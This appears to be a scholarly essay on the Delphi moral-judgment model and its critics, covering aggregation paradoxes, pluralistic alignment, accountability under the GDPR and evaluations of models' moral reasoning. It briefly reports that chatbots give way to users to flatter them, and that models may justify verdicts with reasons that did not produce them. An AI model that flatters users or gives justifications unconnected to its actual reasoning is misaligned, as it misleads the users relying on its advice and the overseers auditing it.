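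Jiang and colleagues call this argument philosophically mistaken. A moral theory can start from inconsistent judgments, as long as the finished theory is consistent. Scientists likewise begin with conflicting observations and resolve the conflicts with better samples or theories. The most common method in moral philosophy is reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts particular judgments and general principles to each other until they fit. Someone might believe that lying is always wrong, and also that it would be right to lie to an attacker about where a friend is. They could give up the judgment about the attacker or add an exception to the rule. If they add an exception, they have to check whether it permits lies they find unacceptable, and revise it if it does.

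The reply is right that diverse judgments can be a starting point. But it describes what a philosopher would do with them, and Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies the way these theories require.

A result in the theory of judgment aggregation, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed, supports the critics' worry better than their own argument does. The critique doesn't mention this result. As an illustration, three people consider whether a father may read his teenage daughter's messages.

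| | She has a right to privacy here | If she has that right, reading them is wrong | Reading them is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent. Yet a majority accepts each of three claims that contradict one another when combined: the daughter has a right to privacy, reading the messages is wrong if she has that right, and reading them isn't wrong. A model that perfectly predicted the majority's answer to every question would therefore contradict itself, and better data would not prevent this. A report of the votes would contain no contradiction, because two of the three people can accept each of the first two claims while only one accepts that reading the messages is wrong.

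Delphi's known inconsistencies probably have a simpler cause. Delphi labeled drumming okay at 12:15 and rude at 12:30, and it is hard to imagine any group of people voting that way. It also correctly rejected killing "a cute bear" but gave the wrong answer for "an ugly bear". These look like errors in generalizing from examples. Jiang and colleagues note that systems like Delphi often have no mechanism to make their answers consistent, and Delphi's training objective scores each answer separately.

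### An attempt to make Delphi consistent

In their 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues add such a mechanism in a system called DelphiHYBRID. For an input such as "shooting a bear to save your child", it works as follows:

1. GPT-3 rephrases the input, for example as "defending your child by shooting a bear", and a parser splits it into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi judges the original, the paraphrases and the parts. A separate program adds judgments from rules such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain", which the team based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality. Another language model helps by inferring likely facts about the event, such as what the person wanted.
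3. The system links every pair of judgments that conflict logically, producing what the team calls a moral constraint graph.
4. An optimization program decides which judgments to keep, and a majority vote among them gives the verdict.

In the optimization step, each judgment i has a weight wᵢ, and xᵢ is 1 if the program keeps it and 0 if it doesn't. The program looks for the choice that maximizes

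Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

where the second sum runs over the conflicting pairs, and xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if at least one judgment of the pair is gone. In other words, the program gains a judgment's weight by keeping it and one point for each conflict it removes. Delphi's judgments of the whole event and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all the others have a weight of 1.

With these weights, the result may be inconsistent. Dropping a judgment of weight 3 loses three points, so it helps only if that judgment conflicts with more than three others that are kept. The final vote could therefore include two contradictory judgments of the whole event.

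DelphiHYBRID still corrects some of Delphi's worst errors. Delphi rated "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral but "mass genocide" and several paraphrases as negative, and DelphiHYBRID rated the original phrase as negative. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on a set of difficult, morally charged questions from the public demo and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. The graph also lets users see which judgments led to a verdict and change rules they disagree with.

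This is closer to reflective equilibrium than anything in the original Delphi, because general principles can overrule particular judgments. But reflective equilibrium also requires revising principles in light of judgments, which the system never does. Most of the conflicts it handles are also between Delphi's answers to different wordings, not between people. If the crowd shared a prejudice, the system would have no conflict to resolve unless the prejudice violated one of Gert's rules. Jiang and colleagues present the system as a demonstration and say that choosing Gert's rules doesn't mean endorsing them.

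### Models that keep disagreement visible

Several of Delphi's makers have also worked on models that don't reduce disagreement to one verdict. Taylor Sorensen, a co-author of the 2025 article, led the work on Value Kaleidoscope, a model that lists the values, rights and duties that bear on a situation and whether each supports or opposes the action. For a lie that spares a friend's feelings, it might list honesty against the lie and kindness in favour of it, leaving the reader to weigh them. This fits value pluralism, the view that several genuine values exist and can conflict.

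Sorensen and colleagues later proposed a research programme for "pluralistic alignment", with three aims that *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses to organize the field. They differ in what a model should do when 60% of people call something wrong and 40% call it okay:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers together. The name comes from the "Overton window" of acceptable political opinions.
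- A steerable model answers from whichever point of view the user or developer selects.
- A distributional model answers "wrong" 60% of the time and "okay" 40% of the time.

The distributional aim suits researchers who want to simulate a survey. It is less suitable for giving advice, because a person who asks once gets one answer and doesn't learn that people disagree. Overton pluralism shows the disagreement, but somebody has to make a normative decision about which answers are reasonable enough to include. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* adds that developers should state whether a model is meant to reflect the judgments of a whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group.

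A machine that has to act can't just list opinions. In 2023 Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton studied a proposal for driverless cars that averages numerical models of individual people's preferences. They considered a majority and a minority, each of whose members agreed among themselves. Even when everyone reported their preferences honestly, the minority got its way in a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population. When people could exaggerate to influence the average, the majority won every disputed case whenever the outcome was stable. Following one randomly chosen person each time would give the minority its proportional share but would make decisions unpredictable.

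Researchers have begun to measure how well general language models match the spread of moral opinion. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas, averaging 32 judgments each, from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They rewrote the posts to make models less likely to recognize them. They then had ten models judge each dilemma as many times as people had, and compared the share of "acceptable" answers from the models with the share from people.

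When people nearly all agreed, the models came close to the human figures. The GPT models were off by an average of 0.25 (25 percentage points) across all the dilemmas, and by 0.34 where people were almost evenly divided. A model that always gave the same answer to an evenly divided question would be off by 0.5, so the models varied their answers, but too little to match people. Their answers often converged on one judgment, usually "acceptable". The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues used Value Kaleidoscope to identify the values in each explanation. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common made up 35.2%.

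This result shows that the models' repeated answers are a poor substitute for a poll. It doesn't show that the models judge badly, since a person who answered the same dilemma 32 times would probably also repeat themselves. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the problem seems at least partly fixable. When Russo and colleagues prompted models with values sampled according to how often people mention them on a given topic, the match with human judgments improved by 64.3%.

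Training on actual percentages also helps. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small Llama model with cross-entropy on the full spread of answers to American opinion surveys. The average distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.22 before training, and 0.13 afterwards on questions it had not seen. This distance reflects how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to make the two match. The survey questions were largely political, and the method needs many answers to each question, which the Norm Bank mostly lacks. As a side effect, a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively.

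A model can reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and models judge 500 items based on the ETHICS dataset and explain their answers. The models often agreed with the human majority, but even then they placed different emphasis on considerations such as harm, respect and keeping promises. Two judges who agree on one case for different reasons may disagree on another, so a high accuracy score is weak evidence that a model will match people's verdicts on cases unlike those in the test.

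A developer cannot tell from these measurements which opinions a system ought to act on. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, mentions the new tests of whether models capture the spread of moral opinion, but finds comparatively little work on how to represent and evaluate normative ethics.

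## Debate, responsibility and the case against automating moral judgment

Suppose a model predicted people's moral judgments perfectly, including how they divide. Talat and colleagues would still object to relying on its verdicts, because they think ethics is something people work out with each other, not a stock of answers that someone can collect. They quote the communication scholar Mike Ananny, who wrote that ethical inquiry is "not a test to be passed". In outline, they argue:

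1. A society's moral views change because some people reject what the rest accept. The abolition of slavery and the growing acceptance of gay and transgender people both depended on such dissent.
2. Dissent can only have this effect if people are able to challenge a moral judgment and can find out which norms lie behind it.
3. A model that hands down verdicts offers neither.
4. Automating moral decisions therefore closes off the process that forms and corrects moral views.

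Talat and colleagues call the outcome "populism without democracy". The verdicts get their authority from the majority, but nobody took part in reaching them and nobody can argue against them.

History supports the claim about dissent, and the claim identifies something missing from even a perfect record of opinion, namely people's reasons. An abolitionist in 1830 held a minority view but had reasons for it, and over the following decades such reasons changed other people's minds. A dataset like the Norm Bank would record the abolitionist's view as a few labels reading "it's wrong", without the reasons.

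It is less clear that a machine's verdicts close off debate, since Delphi's verdicts started one. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* mocked Delphi for rating $15 million an okay amount to spend on Christmas presents for one's children. On a Carnegie Council podcast, the philosopher Colin Allen recalled easily getting Delphi to call it unacceptable to put a system online that gives moral judgments to ordinary users. Visitors contested Delphi loudly but had no way to make their objections count. The critics' claim is more plausible where a verdict takes effect before anyone can object, for instance in a program that screens job applicants.

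### Whether a model can take part in a debate

Talat and colleagues argue that debate requires agency, which language models lack. They rely on two papers. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean, because meaning connects words to what a speaker intends to communicate and to things outside language. Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It can keep up small talk but can't help when an islander asks how to fight off a bear. In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots" that recombine text without understanding it.

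In their 2021 preprint, Talat and colleagues label these findings "no consciousness" and "no agency". They drop both labels in the NAACL version, which is sensible because a lack of understanding is not the same as a lack of consciousness.

Much of what the critics want doesn't depend on whether today's models understand what they write, which is still in dispute. A speed camera understands nothing, yet a driver can challenge the fine because a court can cancel it. A machine that argued brilliantly would be no use to a rejected job applicant if nobody could reverse the rejection. The ability to contest a decision depends on the institutions around the machine, so people can provide it even when the machine has no agency.

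Talat and colleagues have a better case when they object to the wording. The Delphi draft describes the model as having "cultural awareness" and "strong moral reasoning capabilities", though nobody would say "we empowered this elevator with the ability to ascend". Describing a model this way invites readers to treat it as the one responsible for its verdicts.

### Who answers for a verdict

People hold agents, not machines, accountable for what they do. Talat and colleagues argue that Delphi makes it hard to say which agents are accountable for its verdicts. The crowdworkers could each answer for their own judgments, but they don't control how the model uses them and mostly don't know how it does. Whoever labelled killing a bear as wrong never saw the question about genocide that creates jobs. The model combines the labels into new verdicts that no individual holds, and it can't answer for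 them. The developers can say that the verdicts are the crowd's, and the critics describe Delphi as "conveniently not a voice of any particular person, organization, or company".

The developers' statements partly support this. In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues release the Norm Bank "without necessarily endorsing the correctness or appropriateness of those judgements". Such a disclaimer is normal for a scientific dataset, but it would be a poor answer to someone harmed by a system built on that dataset.

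Still, people can be held accountable for a model's verdicts even if responsibility is hard to trace and the model isn't an agent. The Allen Institute chose the data, trained the model and put it online, and it could have kept it offline. Car makers are held responsible for faulty brakes, and a legislature could hold the developers of a moral model responsible for its verdicts in the same way. But somebody has to assign that responsibility in advance, or each party will blame the others.

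Talat and colleagues also suggest that asking people for moral opinions may count as research on human participants, which can require approval from an ethics board. Jiang and colleagues report that their board exempted the rating of Delphi's answers from full review because the risk to the raters was minimal. But such boards protect only the people who supply judgments, not the people the resulting model judges.

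The critics cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, as an example of a law that lets people challenge automated decisions. The right to do so is narrower than their summary suggests. Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. It allows these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

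The GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't cover Delphi's answer to a curious visitor, but they might cover a moral score inside a bank's software. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it, and the same reasoning would presumably apply to a score for character. The critics worry that layers of software would hide such a score from the person it affects. The GDPR partly addresses this by entitling people to meaningful information about the logic of the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make automated decisions easier to justify under a contract while keeping the right to contest them.

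### Seat belts

"Unsafe at any accuracy" adapts the title of *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous designs in American cars. Talat and colleagues mean that a better score wouldn't help, because the danger lies in giving moral judgment to a machine. They suggest that developers build safety features into AI systems, much as a seat belt prevents injuries without any understanding of ethics. They prefer machines that operate according to moral guidelines to machines that do moral reasoning. Under their proposal, models would mainly assist the people who make decisions, and researchers would work on known harms such as demographic bias. Talat and colleagues also compare Delphi to the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked millions of people whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. They argue that both projects assume a future in which machines make decisions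 that people make now, and that this is only one possible future.

Designing a seat belt doesn't require a moral judgment about what counts as harm, because everyone agrees on what it has to prevent, but identifying harm in language often does. A hate-speech filter, for example, has to distinguish abuse from a victim's report of it and from harsh but legitimate criticism. In the revised Delphi paper, Jiang and colleagues tested whether Delphi's training helps with this task. They trained three models on at most a few hundred examples from a hate-speech dataset with four rounds of increasing difficulty. The scores account for both missed cases and false alarms, and the best possible score is 100.

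| Further training | Delphi | Unicorn | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples from the first round | 72.4 | 68.7 | 64.5 |
| 100 examples from each of the four rounds | 82.3 | 78.7 | 79.1 |

Moral training helped the filter, though with 400 examples its lead over plain T5 was only about three points. But the filter didn't need Delphi to decide what hate speech is, because the dataset's makers had already written a definition (abusive speech that targets characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion) that people can read and dispute. The seat-belt proposal is still defensible in a weaker form, in which people settle a norm and publish it, and the machine applies it. Unlike a seat belt, though, the machine would still have to interpret the norm in unclear cases.

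### Whether leaving morality out is neutral

Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, worry instead about AI systems already in use, which screen résumés and steer cars. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* adds decisions about loans. Jiang and colleagues consider regulation and human supervision incomplete safeguards because the systems are too fast, numerous and complex. Leaving moral knowledge out of such a system doesn't make it neutral. For example, GPT-3, which had no special moral training, rated exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as "good".

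That is a good reply to anyone who thinks abstaining is safe, but it doesn't quite answer the critics, who also want to limit the harm and disagree about the means. It also isn't obvious how Delphi would help with the résumés. Delphi labels it "sexist" to prefer a man to a better-qualified woman on the grounds that women often take parental leave, but its makers list how a hiring system could use that information as an open question. A biased screening program produces a score for each applicant, with no sentence about parental leave for Delphi to judge. An auditor who compared the scores of equally qualified men and women would be more likely to find the bias.

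The two sides are closer on advice to people. Delphi's makers also reject its use as an adviser. Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that humans should decide whether and how automated decisions use its moral sense, and proposed that it could alert a human when, say, a text calls for violence. In 2025 they were slightly more open, writing that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to guide people's everyday decisions but leaving it to theorists and society to debate whether a successor might one day give advice. They do not directly answer the argument about contestation in either paper, though in 2022 they listed explanations that would make a model's judgments "traceable and accountable" among their questions for future research.

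The critics' request for teams from several disciplines had some effect. The philosopher Regina Rini joined after the first draft and guided the study's use of ethical theory, though the model was already public by then. Wendell Wallach, who wrote a book on moral machines with Allen, said on the Carnegie Council podcast that Delphi's makers had consulted none of the well-known colleagues he asked. Allen thought the offensive outputs were foreseeable because users had pushed Microsoft's chatbot Tay into similar ones years earlier. He wants people with relevant expertise involved at every stage, from the first idea to the product's use.

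### Models that give reasons

Since the critique, general-purpose chatbots have come to answer moral questions at length, give reasons and reconsider when a user objects. A user can point out that a friend had asked for the lie, and the model can take that into account, which Delphi's format never allowed. But users can contest answers only to a limited extent, because a revision normally affects one conversation and the next user gets the old answer. A model may also give way to flatter the user, as the chatbots in the experiments on quarrels did, whether or not the user's objection is sound.

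Models also act as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so the future that the critics called only possible has partly arrived. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that such agents have to reason about ethics on the spot unless developers restrict them so tightly that every moral question can be foreseen. This supports Delphi's makers, because a person who assists or approves can't review each step of a task that an agent finishes in minutes.

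If models are going to reason about ethics, people need to check how well they do it. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models, and tallied what the papers tested.

| What the evaluation covered | Papers (of 69) |
|---|---|
| Verdicts on cases | 68 |
| Agreement of verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Justifications for verdicts | 33 |
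| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Ability to adopt a different moral outlook on request | 13 |
| Whether verdicts fall within a reasonable range | 10 |
| Recognizing that more information is needed | 3 |
| Whether the stated reasons actually produced the verdict | 0 |

The zero matters most for the critics' demand for openness. A model can reach a verdict in one way and then justify it in another, with reasons a thoughtful person might give. A user who refutes those reasons hasn't addressed whatever produced the verdict. Snoswell and colleagues add that models understand moral concepts much better than they act on them, so a good answer in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent will do.

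Snoswell and colleagues cite the NAACL paper for the complaint that crowdworkers are unrepresentative. They call their own objection more fundamental, which is that reasonable people don't agree on the answers to most hard moral questions. Talat and colleagues had already made nearly the same objection, but the two groups draw opposite conclusions from it. Snoswell and colleagues want to build better moral advisers, and would judge them as people judge each other, by whether their verdicts are reasonable, their justifications sound, their answers consistent and their mistakes understandable.

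Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to measure reasoning directly. They compare Delphi to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions, which would reproduce people's common errors, so nobody would call it good at mathematics. In their experiments, six language models and a group of lay people had to read short scenarios, pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach a judgment and name any missing information. Nearly 600 raters in each experiment then compared pairs of answers.

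On 12 scenarios from published datasets, no model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the task's five parts, and GPT-4o did better on four. Based on its estimated score for spotting relevant features, raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. In the second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished scenarios that mixed the moral features with many irrelevant details. Three models did significantly worse than lay people at spotting the relevant features. By the same estimate, raters would prefer the answer of the weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to the human one about 41% of the time. Once a model had picked its features, its reasons and conclusions were about as good as people's.

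Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests overestimate models by doing the hardest part for them. This is plausible, but the second set of scenarios was new as well as cluttered, so part of the drop may come from the published scenarios being in the models' training data. The raters also didn't prefer professional philosophers' answers to lay people's. Either philosophers have no advantage in everyday dilemmas or the raters rewarded answers that sounded convincing. Newer models have since replaced all six and may do better.

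### Written values and public input

A developer can base a model's values on something other than crowdsourced moral judgments. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution that it uses to train them. The document mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, and it keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. When aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic also writes that it wants Claude to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry, which is closer to the critics' view of ethics than anything in Delphi's training.

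A critic can quote a sentence of Anthropic's constitution and argue against it, which is hardly possible with the Norm Bank's 1.7 million items. Anthropic also can't attribute the values to a crowd, because it wrote them down itself. But the constitution states what the company wants, and training may fall short of that. Readers can't tell from the text which passage, if any, led to a particular answer. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts, but it alone decides what the constitution contains.

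Delphi was more open than Claude in one respect. On Delphi's project page, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues offer the Norm Bank to anyone who fills out a form, and the trained model on request by email. Anthropic publishes neither Claude's training data nor the model itself.

In an earlier experiment, Collective Constitutional AI (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a small model on it. This constitution overlapped by roughly half with the one Anthropic was using. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution and did about as well at language and mathematics.

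Unlike Delphi's crowdworkers, these participants knew they were writing rules for a machine, but they still didn't debate the rules. The voting platform, Polis, has no reply function, so a participant who disagreed with a statement could only vote against it or add another. The researchers left out statements that divided the participants, although dissent matters most on those statements.

| | Openness about norms | Contestation | Accountability | Participation |
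|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Data on request, but no norm given for a verdict | None for users; crowdworkers corrected some answers later | Known developer, which doesn't endorse the verdicts | Crowdworkers supplied labels, with no say over their use |
| General-purpose chatbots | Reasons on request, possibly not the real ones | Within one conversation | Known company | Usually none |
| Anthropic's 2026 constitution | Published text with reasons | Public criticism, which the company may ignore | Company is the stated author | Comments from chosen experts |
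| Collective Constitutional AI | Published principles and votes | Votes and counter-proposals before training, none afterwards | Company and partner ran the process | About 1,000 Americans |

All four do worst on the demand for contestation, if contestation means putting an objection to someone who has to listen and can change the result. Under the GDPR, a European whose bank's software refuses a loan often has that right, but a person who follows a chatbot's advice to end a friendship does not, because formally they made the decision themselves.
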